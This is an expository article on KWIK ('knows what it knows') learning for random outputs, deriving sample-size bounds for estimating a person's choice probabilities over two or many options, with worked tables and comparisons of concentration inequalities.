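# KWIK learning of probabilities and noisy outputs, and its use for imitating people who choose at random

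## Learners that may say "I don't know", and what randomness changes

KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning is a framework in machine learning theory in which a program receives a series of inputs and, for each one, must either give a prediction within a set accuracy or answer "I don't know", written ⊥. It may answer ⊥ only a limited number of times. The framework covers tasks in which each input has one fixed output and tasks in which the outputs are random.

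Suppose a person receives the same request many times and picks option A 70% of the time and option B 30% of the time. Seeing them pick A once doesn't reveal this 70/30 split, because someone who always picks A, or picks it half the time, could have made the same choice. A program that imitates this person has to reproduce the split, so it matters how many choices the program must see before it can stop asking.

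People do vary in this way. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 US adults the same survey questions twice, two weeks apart, and the two answers agreed 79.5% of the time. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, subjects given a choice between two nearly equal options a second time chose the same one in 70.8% of cases. These agreement rates are not choice probabilities, since a person who picked A with probability 0.7, independently each time, would match their own earlier choice with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Park and colleagues also list measurement error and real drift in attitudes among the possible causes of disagreement.

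### The protocol

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) introduced the framework in *Knows What It Knows* for reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and seeing the results. In their opening example, a program must find the cheapest of three paths through a small network. If it walks the middle path first, it can fit a plausible cost formula to what it has seen, estimate 14 for the top path and 13 for the middle one, and stay on the middle path forever, even though the top path really costs 12. A program that tracks which costs its data determine would detect that the cost of one edge on the top path is still unknown, and would try that path. The idea of answering "I don't know" instead of making a mistake is older, and *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, traces it to earlier work on "reliable learning".

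A run of the protocol goes as follows.

1. The learner and the environment both know a hypothesis class H, which is a set of functions from inputs to outputs, and two numbers, ε and δ. The environment picks a target function h* from H and keeps it hidden.
2. The environment picks an input x and shows it to the learner.
3. The learner commits to a prediction ŷ, or it defers by answering ⊥.
4. If the learner commits, ŷ must lie within ε of the true output y = h*(x). A single prediction outside that margin makes the whole run a failure. The learner sees no observation.
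5. If the learner defers, it sees one observation z of the output. The run then returns to step 2.

The learner must meet two requirements. The probability of a failed run must be at most δ, and the number of deferrals in a run must stay below a limit B(ε, δ), called the KWIK bound. Ideally, this bound grows only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H. A learner could meet the first requirement alone by always deferring, or the second alone by always guessing.

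The environment may choose its inputs adversarially. It may also be adaptive, picking each input after seeing everything that has happened so far, whereas an oblivious environment fixes all its inputs in advance. KWIK learning allows for such environments because when a program acts on its predictions, its actions affect which inputs come next, and the inputs need not follow a fixed distribution.

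Step 1 also assumes realizability, meaning that the true function belongs to H. The accuracy guarantee depends on this assumption, but Li and colleagues want the limit on deferrals to hold even when realizability fails. A learner with the wrong hypothesis class could therefore stop deferring and be confidently wrong. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, relaxed the assumption by allowing some approximation error and found that learning can become substantially slower even on simple problems.

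Two older models of learning are useful comparisons for KWIK. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the learner studies labelled examples from a fixed distribution and must then predict well on new inputs from the same distribution. In the mistake-bound model, the inputs may be adversarial, as in KWIK, but the learner predicts every time and may make a limited number of mistakes. Balsubramani (2015) explains in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* that any KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bound learner if it guesses wherever it would have deferred. The reverse conversion can require far more deferrals than the original learner made mistakes. Sayedi and colleagues give the example of a function that is positive on exactly one of 2ⁿ inputs. A mistake-bound learner makes only one mistake if it predicts "negative" until it is wrong, while a KWIK learner may have to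 defer 2ⁿ − 1 times.

### What the learner predicts and what it sees

The protocol distinguishes the target y from the observation z, and the two differ when outputs are random. Li and colleagues list three cases. Without noise, z = y. In the coin case, y is a probability, and z is 1 with probability y and 0 otherwise. With additive noise, z is y plus a random error that averages zero. The target can also be a distribution over several outcomes, with z a single outcome drawn from it. In every case, a prediction is accurate if it is close to y. A learner that predicts 0.7 for the person above is therefore exactly right, even when the person picks B.

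Predicting the choice itself would be a poor aim, because a set of options that contains the person's next choice at least 90% of the time has to include both A and B, and is therefore uninformative. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) makes the general point that with noisy yes-or-no labels, the useful quantity to estimate is the probability of the label.

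The simplest KWIK algorithm is memorization. The first time an input appears, the learner defers and records the output in a table. After that, it repeats the recorded output. Without noise, this works for any function on a finite set of inputs, and the KWIK bound is the number of inputs, because the learner defers only once on each.

With noise, the table stores a single draw instead of a probability. For the 70/30 person and ε = 0.1, a learner that first sees A records that A has probability 1, which is off by 0.3, and a learner that first sees B records 0, which is off by 0.7. Both errors exceed ε, so the run fails as soon as the same request comes up again, whatever the value of δ. Memorizing can also fail when the source is nearly deterministic. If a person picks A with probability 0.95 in each of twenty situations, a memorizing learner gets all twenty entries within 0.1 only if it sees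 A every time, which has probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

The solution is to defer several times on the same input and average the results. The number of deferrals then depends on ε and δ, even if there is only one input. Li and colleagues remark of a biased coin that one deferral would be enough if the learner could observe the probability itself.

Noise also defeats a second simple method, discarding every hypothesis that an observation contradicts. Seeing the person choose B rules out "always A" but not 70/30 or 50/50. B has probability 0.3 under 70/30 and 0.5 under 50/50, so the observation only shifts the evidence toward 50/50 by a factor of 5/3. For this reason, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) note in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that a random source makes learning by single elimination impossible.

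### Randomness and ignorance

A learner that cannot predict the person's next choice may still know the 70/30 split. The remaining uncertainty then comes from the choice itself, and more observations will not reduce it. If the learner does not know the split, more observations help. The literature calls the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. *JUCAL* (2026) explains that someone who knew the distribution of outcomes exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty, even if several outcomes remained possible. A KWIK learner should defer only because of epistemic uncertainty, so once it knows the split to within ε it should commit, however unpredictable the next choice is.

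A predicted probability does not show whether the learner has learned the true probability or is still uncertain about it. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns heads a probability of 50%. The model may have learned that the coin is fair, or it may be unable to tell which of two coins with opposite biases it has. Distinguishing these cases requires more than one flip of the same coin. If the two biased coins land heads with probability 0.9 and 0.1, two flips of either coin agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, compared with 0.5 for a fair coin. The paper uses this idea to train a model on pairs of independent answers to each question, so that it learns to predict the second answer from the first. If seeing the first answer improves the prediction of the second, the model had not yet learned the distribution. A KWIK learner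 gets repeated answers by deferring again when the same input returns.

Whether a person's choices count as random depends on what the learner takes as its input. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty relative to a chosen class of models, because a richer model may predict what a simpler one treats as noise. For example, a person who always picks A on weekdays and B at weekends picks A about 71% of the time. These choices look random to a learner given only the request, but a learner that is also given the day can predict each one without using probabilities.

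More data reduces a learner's ignorance only if the data is informative about what the learner doesn't know. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a two-input example. A hidden fair coin flip fixes the label at input 1, and the labels at input 0 are fresh coin flips unrelated to it. A learner that sees only labels from input 0 learns nothing about input 1, even after a million of them, but a single label from input 1 reveals the hidden flip. If the labels at input 1 are noisy, the learner's ignorance shrinks geometrically with each label it sees there, and labels from input 0 still don't help. The KWIK protocol avoids this problem because the observation after a deferral is always for the input on which the learner deferred.

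### Three distances between distributions

For a coin, "within ε" means that the predicted and true probabilities differ by at most ε. Extending this to a distribution over several options requires a distance between distributions, and three are in common use. Let P(a) be the probability that the person picks option a, and Q(a) the learner's prediction of that probability.

- Total variation distance is ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event.
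- KL divergence is Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a)), the expected log ratio of the two probabilities when the person makes the choice.
- Squared Hellinger distance is Σ (√P(a) − √Q(a))². Some authors halve it. The form without the half, which runs from 0 to 2, is the one that Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, use.

The table compares two predictions with the person who picks A with probability 0.7.

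| Predicted probabilities of A and B | Total variation | KL divergence | Squared Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.082 | 0.042 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.327 |

With two options, total variation is the error in the probability of A. By that measure, the second prediction, which a memorizing learner would give after seeing A once, is only moderately worse than the first. But its KL divergence is infinite, because it gives zero probability to an option the person sometimes chooses.

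KL divergence has the advantage of adding up over successive steps. Over ten independent choices, the divergence of the 50/50 prediction grows tenfold, to 0.82, while its total variation distance rises from 0.20 to about 0.48 and cannot exceed 1. KL divergence is not a true metric, as *Extremum Problems with Total Variation Distance and their Applications* (2013) points out. For example, swapping P and Q in the first row changes it from 0.082 to 0.087. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, which is 0.203 in the first row, barely above the true 0.20.

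Foster and colleagues prefer squared Hellinger distance to KL divergence because it stays finite where KL divergence does not, which makes it convenient for learners that train on the logarithm of their predicted probabilities. According to *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), imitating an expert is, in the worst case, essentially equivalent to learning the distribution of the expert's whole course of action in Hellinger distance.

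### A person as the source of observations

The protocol carries over to imitation with little change. The input is the situation the person faces, including any history that matters. The target is the distribution of choices that the demonstrator, the person being imitated, would make in that situation. When the imitator defers, the demonstrator chooses the action, and that one choice is the observation. Arbital's *Reliable prediction* describes this use of KWIK for predicting human answers. The predictor answers where it is reliable, and otherwise asks the human and learns from the reply.

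Cohen and colleagues illustrate a demonstrator of this kind with a travel agent who arranges restaurants for demanding clients. For each request she decides whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, plenty of vegetarian dishes and so on, and she varies her answers because many clients want a different style from night to night. She works by intuition and could not write down the probabilities she uses, so an imitator has to learn them by asking what she would choose tonight.

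Realizability becomes an assumption about the person being imitated. Foster and colleagues assume that the learner's class of policies contains the expert's own, where a policy is a rule that assigns a distribution of actions to every situation. For the 70/30 person facing a single request, this is a mild assumption because the class can contain every possible split, but it does require the person's split to be stable.

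Allowing for adversarial inputs also makes sense in imitation, because an imitator's actions change the situations it will meet. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), which studies an agent that may ask a mentor to show what they would do, assumes that an agent in the real world will probably never see exactly the same state again. If so, an imitator cannot collect repeated choices for each situation, and has to assume something about how the demonstrator's choices in one situation relate to those in another.

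## Estimating one probability

The simplest random target is a single probability. A person repeatedly faces the same situation and picks option A each time with an unknown probability p, which the learner has to predict to within ε. Li and colleagues treat this as learning the bias of a coin, with heads standing for A.

### The coin-learning algorithm

The algorithm fixes a number m before it starts. It defers on the first m occasions, records 1 for each A and 0 for each B, and averages the records to get an estimate p̂. From then on it predicts p̂ every time and never defers again. The KWIK bound is therefore m itself, and m only has to be large enough that p̂ lies within ε of p with probability at least 1 − δ. Li and colleagues choose

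m = (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ), rounded up.

This number comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average of independent, bounded observations is far from its expected value. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves it as follows for observations of 0 or 1.

1. Let W be the number of As in m observations, so that its expected value is mp. For any λ > 0, W exceeds mp by at least mε exactly when e^(λ(W − mp)) is at least e^(λmε).
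2. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its expected value divided by c. The probability in step 1 is therefore at most the expected value of e^(λ(W − mp)), divided by e^(λmε).
3. Because the observations are independent, that expected value is a product of m factors, one for each observation. Each factor is at most e^(λ²/8), whatever p is. The probability is then at most e^(mλ²/8 − λmε).
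4. The choice λ = 4ε makes this expression smallest and gives e^(−2mε²).

The same argument applies to estimates that are too low, so p̂ differs from p by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

Step 3 fails without independence, and the average may then never approach p. For example, someone who picks at random the first time and repeats that pick out of habit gives the learner m copies of one observation.

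The table shows the number of observations for several levels of ε and δ.

| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.05 | 185 | 738 | 18,445 |
| δ = 0.005 | 300 | 1,199 | 29,958 |
| δ = 0.0005 | 415 | 1,659 | 41,471 |

Halving ε quadruples the number of observations needed because the typical error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. For a person who picks A 70% of the time, the standard deviation of p̂ is √(0.21/m), which is 0.034 after 185 observations and 0.017 after 740. With δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that an estimate from ten choices is within 0.43 of the true probability.

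Reducing δ takes few extra observations because the probability of a large error falls exponentially as m grows. Each tenfold cut in δ adds ln(10)/(2ε²) observations, or about 115 at ε = 0.1. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance of the observations, would require 1/(4ε²δ) of them. At ε = 0.1, that is 500 for δ = 0.05. For δ = 0.0005 it is 50,000, compared with 415 under Hoeffding's inequality.

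Hoeffding's inequality is somewhat loose because it holds for every p and every m. For a fair coin with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it gives a sample size of 185, while the normal approximation gives about 96.

### Why the count must grow as 1/ε²

A better algorithm could reduce the constant, but the number of observations would still grow as 1/ε². Suppose the learner knows that p, the probability that the person picks A, is either slightly above ½ + ε or slightly below ½ − ε. No estimate is within ε of both values, so an estimate that is accurate to within ε shows which value is right. Estimating p this accurately therefore takes at least as many observations as telling the two values apart.

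*The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* (2025), a paper on learning payment contracts from data, proves that telling the coins apart takes at least (1/(16ε²)) ln(1/(4δ)) flips when ε is below ¼. The proof compares the distributions that the two coins give to whole sequences of m flips. If D is the total variation distance between these distributions, any decision rule picks the wrong coin with probability at least ½(1 − D) in the worse of the two cases. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality states that 1 − D is at least half of e^(−KL), where KL is the KL divergence between the sequences. KL divergence adds up over independent flips, and for one flip it is

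2ε ln((½ + ε)/(½ − ε)), which is less than 16ε².

The error probability is therefore at least ¼e^(−16mε²), and keeping it below δ gives the bound on m.

The square of ε comes from two effects. For small ε, a single flip shifts the log odds between the two coins by only about 4ε. The shift also favours the wrong coin almost as often as the right one, with probabilities ½ − ε and ½ + ε. These probabilities differ by 2ε, so the average gain per flip is about 4ε × 2ε = 8ε².

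At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the proven minimum is 11 flips. A majority vote needs about 65 flips to be right 95% of the time, so neither this minimum nor Hoeffding's 185 is exact. But both formulas grow as ln(1/δ)/ε², so the number of flips needed is known up to a constant factor. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives a similar proof for a fair coin and a slightly biased one, and notes that the argument covers every possible decision rule.

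*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) applies the two-coin argument to human choices. In its model, a person picks the better of two options with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βg)), where g is the difference in value between the options and β is how strongly that difference affects the choice. Identifying the better option with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 3.24/(βg)² observed choices, so halving the difference in value quadruples this minimum. If β is zero, the person picks each option with probability 1/2, and the better option can't be identified from any number of choices.

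### Many separate situations

A person may have a different p in each situation. Li and colleagues handle this with the input-partition algorithm, which runs a separate learner for each situation and passes each input to the matching learner. With S situations, each learner uses the same ε but an allowed failure probability of δ/S.

Each estimate needs a smaller failure probability than the whole run because a single bad estimate makes the run a failure. If 100 estimates each failed independently with probability 0.05, all of them would be accurate with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. By the union bound, the probability that at least one estimate fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities. So if each of the 100 estimates fails with probability at most 0.0005, all of them succeed with probability at least 0.95, whether or not the failures are independent.

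For 100 situations at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, each situation needs (1/(2 × 0.1²)) ln(2/0.0005) observations, which rounds up to 415, so the KWIK bound is 41,500. Most of the increase from 185, the bound for a single situation, comes from the number of situations, since the union bound raises the observations needed for each one only from 185 to 415. With 10,000 situations, each would need 645 observations, for a total of 6.45 million.

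The environment may present the situations in any order. A learner that has seen one situation 415 times and another only twice gives an estimate in the first and defers in the second. If a situation is rare, its deferrals can be spread over a very long run, so the bound limits the total number of deferrals but not how long the learner takes to stop deferring.

Li and colleagues use the same method in reinforcement learning, with one coin for each combination of state, action and possible next state. They note that most efficient algorithms in that field already work this way. The algorithm treats the situations as unrelated. The total can be much lower if the learner can assume that similar situations have similar probabilities.

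If a person never varies, a learner can memorize their choices from one observation per situation, or 100 in all, but only if it knows in advance that they never vary. Otherwise, it might see the person pick A several times in a row and still be unable to rule out an occasional B. Someone who picks B 10% of the time picks A m times in a row with probability 0.9ᵐ, which first falls below 0.05 at m = 29. For someone who picks B 1% of the time, the run must reach 299 before its probability falls below 0.05.

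### When fewer observations suffice

Even 299 is far below the 18,445 observations that Hoeffding's inequality requires at ε = 0.01, because the inequality must hold even for the most variable source, a fair coin. A single observation has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.21 at p = 0.7 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. When the variance is low, the average gets close to p after fewer observations.

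Bernstein's inequality uses the variance V and requires (2V/ε² + 2/(3ε)) ln(2/δ) observations. At p = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 977. When V is very small, the second term dominates and the number of observations grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². This doesn't contradict the two-coin argument, which concerns probabilities near ½.

A learner can't apply Bernstein's inequality directly, because V depends on the p it is trying to estimate. Empirical Bernstein bounds replace V with the variance of the sample, V̂, and add a margin for the error in V̂. *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (2009) proves that the square root of V exceeds the square root of V̂ by more than √(2 ln(1/δ)/(m − 1)) with probability at most δ. This leads to a bound that the learner can compute from its data. With probability at least 1 − δ, p̂ differs from p by at most

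√(2V̂ ln(4/δ)/m) + 7 ln(4/δ)/(3(m − 1)).

For the person with p = 0.99, this falls to 0.01 after about 2,500 observations. For the 70/30 person and ε = 0.1, it falls to 0.1 after about 360 observations, almost twice the 185 required with Hoeffding's bound. The variance of that person's choices is close to the maximum, so accounting for it reduces the number of observations very little, and the second term is large when m is small.

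The second term is still necessary. *BARS* (2026), a paper on sampling methods that may refuse to answer, notes that the first term is zero when all the observations agree. Without the second term, two identical choices would produce an interval of zero width, and the 70/30 person's first two choices are identical 58% of the time.

*Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables* (2020) measured how many observations several methods needed to accurately estimate the mean of each of five sources with progressively lower variance. As the variance fell, the number stayed roughly the same for a method based on Hoeffding's inequality and dropped for the methods that adapt to the variance. The paper's proposed method needed 14% to 34% fewer observations than the next best for each source. These tests required the error to be small relative to the mean, which is a stricter goal than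 "within ε" when an action is rare.

### Checking after every observation

The coin-learning algorithm sets the number of observations, m, in advance and uses its estimate only after collecting them all. An adaptive learner, which takes advantage of low variance, has to decide when to stop while it is collecting data, because it can find out how variable the person is only from their choices. It checks its confidence interval repeatedly and commits to an estimate once the interval is narrow enough.

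Ordinary confidence intervals do not account for adaptive stopping. A 95% interval contains p with probability 0.95 when the sample size is chosen in advance, but an adaptive learner stops soonest when its sample happens to vary less than the person's choices really do.

Suppose a learner is imitating the 70/30 person with ε = 0.1, using the standard approximate 95% interval, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/m). It starts checking the interval after ten choices and commits to p̂ as soon as the ± term is at most 0.1. The first ten choices are all A with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. The ± term is then zero, so the learner commits to a prediction of 1. If one of the first ten choices is B and the next ten are all A, it commits to 0.95 after twenty. In total, the learner commits to a prediction above 0.8 in about 7.8% of runs. If the number of observations were instead fixed in advance at 81, which is enough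 to bring the ± term down to 0.1 at p = 0.7, this would happen in only about 3% of runs.

If the learner keeps checking an ordinary interval forever as data accumulates, the interval is certain to exclude the true p at some point. Its width shrinks as 1/√m, but by the law of the iterated logarithm, the largest deviations of the average from p shrink more slowly, by a factor that grows as √(ln ln m).

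The solution is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Chugg and Ramdas (2025), in *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices*, note that this is equivalent to the interval being valid at every stopping time, however the learner uses its data to decide when to stop.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to divide δ among the checks. *BARS* allows a failure probability of 6δ/(π²t²) at the check after observation t. Since the sum of 1/t² over all t is π²/6, these probabilities add up to δ. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) applies the same idea to Hoeffding's inequality, so that a system can stop asking for labels as soon as its bound is tight enough. This method is simple, but for the person with p = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it raises the empirical Bernstein count from about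 2,500 to about 13,600. If the learner checks only at five sample sizes chosen in advance and allows δ/5 for each, the count is about 3,400.

A betting argument can cover all times without dividing δ among them. For each candidate value of p, a hypothetical gambler starts with one dollar and bets on the person's choices at the odds that candidate implies. If the candidate is the true p, the bets are fair, so by Ville's inequality the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/δ dollars is at most δ. The learner discards a candidate once the gambler betting against it has reached 1/δ dollars (20 dollars for δ = 0.05). It commits when every remaining candidate is within ε of p̂.

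The gambler also needs a strategy. A simple one divides the dollar evenly among all possible probabilities and bets each share as if its probability were the true one. After m choices, k of them A, the gambler betting against p has

1 / [(m + 1) · C(m, k) · pᵏ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ] dollars,

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. The table compares this method with a single empirical Bernstein check at δ = 0.05. The counts are approximate and assume that the person picks A exactly as often as p implies. Hoeffding's inequality requires 185 observations at ε = 0.1 and 18,445 at ε = 0.01, whatever p is.

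| p | Empirical Bernstein, one check, ε = 0.1 | Betting, any number of checks, ε = 0.1 | Empirical Bernstein, one check, ε = 0.01 | Betting, any number of checks, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 270 | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.7 | 360 | 260 | 20,000 | 34,000 |
| 0.95 | 190 | 120 | 6,000 | 8,700 |
| 0.99 | 140 | 80 | 2,500 | 2,700 |

Continuous checking is therefore practical when the person is nearly deterministic. When the choices are close to evenly split, it needs more observations than Hoeffding's fixed count, and about twice as many at ε = 0.01.

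*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) treats Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein and betting sequences as interchangeable, as long as they hold at all times. It adds that betting can be more efficient but requires more choices, such as the betting strategy.

Chugg and Ramdas give a new empirical Bernstein sequence with an explicit formula. In their tests it is wider than the best earlier formula at first, but narrower from roughly 500 to 1,000 observations onward, so it would help a learner with ε = 0.01 more than one with ε = 0.1. It also remains valid when the probability changes over time, and then it tracks the average probability so far. A variant shrinks at the fastest possible rate, set by the law of the iterated logarithm, but its advantage appears only in very large samples.

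A learner can combine an adaptive rule with Hoeffding's fixed count by giving half of δ to each and committing as soon as either condition is met. For 100 situations at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, splitting δ raises the maximum number of observations per situation from 415 to 450. In a situation where the person picks one option 95% of the time, the learner can typically commit after about 230 observations using the betting rule. If 90 of the 100 situations are like this and the other 10 are close to evenly split, the learner defers about 25,000 times, compared with 41,500 with Hoeffding's count alone.

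## Estimating a distribution over many actions

With more than two options, the learner has to predict a probability for each one. Suppose a person picks one of N options, with unknown probabilities, each time the same situation comes up. Li and colleagues treat this as learning the bias of an N-sided die. The learner defers m times, records the fraction of choices that went to each option, and predicts those fractions from then on.

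A prediction is accurate if its total variation distance from the person's true distribution is at most ε. *How Does Independence Help Generalization?* (2022) uses the same distance because an imitator whose distribution is within ε of the person's also gets an average score within ε of the person's, under any rule that scores actions between 0 and 1.

### From N² to N

Balsubramani describes dice learning as N coin problems, one for each option (A or not A, B or not B, and so on). Every choice provides an observation for all N coins, so the learner needs only as many observations as the hardest coin requires.

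The simplest analysis applies the coin bound to each option. Total variation is half the sum of N errors, so it stays within ε if every frequency is within 2ε/N of the true probability. With an allowed failure probability of δ/N for each coin, the coin bound becomes

m = (N²/(8ε²)) ln(2N/δ).

For ten options, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 7,490 observations. The N² arises because each frequency must be within 2ε/N of the truth instead of within ε. This requires N/2 times the accuracy, or five times for ten options, and the number of observations grows with the square of the accuracy.

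This analysis overestimates the number of observations needed because it assumes every option's frequency varies as much as a fair coin's. The observed frequency of an option with probability P(a) has standard deviation √(P(a)(1 − P(a))/m). The probabilities add up to 1, so when there are many options, most are rare and have small errors. If all N are equally likely, each error is about 1/√(Nm) and the N errors add up to about √(N/m). For any distribution, the average total variation error is at most ½√((N − 1)/m). Keeping it below ε takes a number of observations proportional to N/ε² rather than N²/ε².

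The published KWIK bound for dice learning has this lower order of growth. It is

m = (N/(8ε²)) ln(2N/δ),

which is the separate-coins formula with N in place of N². The standard proof allows likely options a larger error than unlikely ones, but it establishes only the order of growth and leaves the constant open.

### The constant in the published bound

A two-sided die is a coin, so the published bound can be compared with the coin bound at N = 2. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the published bound requires 150 observations and the coin bound requires 265.

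For a fair coin, 150 observations are too few. The standard deviation of the frequency is 0.5/√150, or 0.041, so an error of 0.1 is 2.45 standard deviations. Under the normal approximation, a larger error has probability 1.4%, above the guaranteed 1%. The exact binomial probability is 1.1% if an error of exactly 0.1 is acceptable and 1.8% if it isn't.

The shortfall grows as δ shrinks. The published formula multiplies ln(1/δ) by N/(8ε²), which at N = 2 is half the coin bound's factor of 1/(2ε²). At δ = 0.0001 the formula requires 265 observations, and with that many the estimate for a fair coin fails about 0.1% of the time, roughly ten times the allowed rate. The constant 1/8 is therefore too small for two options, although the order of growth in N and ε is right.

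### A count that holds for every N

A safer count comes from the other definition of total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. An event here is a set of options, such as "A or C".

1. If the learner's frequencies are more than ε from the truth in total variation, there is at least one set of options whose combined frequency is too high by more than ε.
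2. For any one set, each choice either falls in the set or doesn't, so the set behaves like a coin. By Hoeffding's inequality, its frequency is too high by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2mε²).
3. There are 2ᴺ sets of options. By the union bound, the probability that any of them is too high by ε or more is at most 2ᴺe^(−2mε²).
4. Setting this equal to δ gives m = (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2ε²), rounded up.

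Only sets whose frequency is too high need checking, because when a set's frequency is too low, the frequency of the remaining options is too high by the same amount. The result is a form of Weissman's inequality, which is usually stated in terms of the ℓ1 distance. This distance is the sum of the absolute differences, and it equals twice the total variation distance.

Suppose there are N = 10 options, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Then N ln 2 is 6.93 and ln(1/δ) is 3.00. Dividing their sum by 0.02 and rounding up gives 497 observations. The table compares the three formulas at the same ε and δ.

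| Options | Separate coins | Published bound | All sets of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 220 | 110 | 220 |
| 10 | 7,490 | 749 | 497 |
| 100 | about 1.04 million | 10,368 | 3,616 |
| 1,000 | about 132 million | 132,458 | 34,808 |

The empty set and the set of all options always have the correct frequency, so 2ᴺ − 2 can replace 2ᴺ in step 3. For two options, this reduces the last column to 185, the ordinary coin bound. With five or more options and δ at most 0.05, the published bound exceeds the proven count, so it is safe but requires more observations than necessary.

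The last formula adds N and ln(1/δ), while the other two multiply them. This difference matters when the learner must divide δ among many situations. With ten options in each of 100 situations, δ/S is 0.0005, and the count per situation rises from 497 to 727. The KWIK bound for the whole run is then 72,700, compared with 41,500 when each situation has two options. The published bound would give 132,500.

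The terms for N and δ are added because the number of options, N, determines the average error, while δ limits the chance of an error well above that average. Changing one of the m observations changes the total variation error by at most 1/m, so the error exceeds its average by t or more with probability at most e^(−2mt²), regardless of the number of options. This argument gives a bound that is looser than 497 observations for ten options but tighter than the table's last column once N exceeds about 150. For 1,000 options, the bound is 28,993 observations.

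Even 497 observations are more than most people would require. If all ten options are equally likely, about 300 are enough by a normal approximation.

A person who favours a few options is even easier to learn. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) measures how spread out a distribution is by its half-norm, the square of Σ√P(a), which is N when all N options are equally likely. After m observations, the average total variation error is at most ½√(half-norm/m). Suppose someone picks one of 100 options 90% of the time and divides the rest evenly among the other 99. The half-norm is about 17, and the average error falls to 0.1 after at most 420 observations, compared with a limit of 2,475 for an arbitrary distribution over 100 options. The learner can't use the smaller limit to plan the number of observations in advance, because the half-norm depends on the unknown distribution.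 When the number of options is unlimited, no number of observations chosen in advance is enough for every possible person.

### Why the count must grow with N

No algorithm can avoid the factor N. To see why, divide the options into N/2 pairs, and suppose the person chooses one option in each pair with probability (1 + 8ε)/N and the other with probability (1 − 8ε)/N. The learner knows all of this except which option in each pair is more likely.

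Each pair whose two actions the learner ranks in the wrong order adds at least 8ε/N to the total variation error. A prediction within ε of the true distribution can therefore misrank at most N/8 of the N/2 pairs, so it must identify the more likely action in at least three quarters of them.

Within a pair, the favourite gets a share of ½ + 4ε, so finding it is a two-coin problem that takes on the order of 1/ε² observations. Each choice the person makes gives information about only one pair. With N/2 pairs, the learner needs on the order of N/ε² observations in all.

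*Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* has a lemma for dice of this kind, with an even number of at least 16 options and ε below 1/16. It also proves, by the biased-coin argument, that any estimator needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² observations. Both requirements apply, so the number of observations must grow at least in proportion to (N + ln(1/δ))/ε². The count from all sets of options grows at the same rate, so it is within a constant factor of the best possible.

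### Options the learner has never seen

Underestimating the probability of a rare action adds little to the total variation distance. If a person picks an option 1% of the time, giving it zero probability adds at most 0.01 to the learner's total variation error, but makes the KL divergence infinite.

Raw frequencies often contain such zeros. An option with probability 0.01 is missing from 185 choices about 16% of the time, and one with probability 0.001 is missing from 497 choices about 61% of the time. No fixed number of observations m is enough for everyone, since a person may have an option rare enough to be missing with probability above δ. The average KL divergence of raw frequencies is also infinite, because there is always some chance of missing an option.

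The solution is to pretend that every option has already appeared a little. Add-λ smoothing predicts

(n(a) + λ)/(m + Nλ),

where n(a) is the number of times the person picked option a. As *Concentration Bounds for Discrete Distribution Estimation in KL Divergence* (2023) explains, λ = 1 gives the Laplace estimator and λ = ½ the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator.

Suppose a person picks A, B and C with probabilities 0.68, 0.30 and 0.02, and in 20 choices the learner sees 14 As, 6 Bs and no Cs.

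| Estimator | A | B | C | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw frequencies | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.020 | infinite |
| Krichevsky–Trofimov, λ = ½ | 0.674 | 0.302 | 0.023 | 0.006 | 0.0003 |
| Laplace, λ = 1 | 0.652 | 0.304 | 0.043 | 0.028 | 0.0086 |

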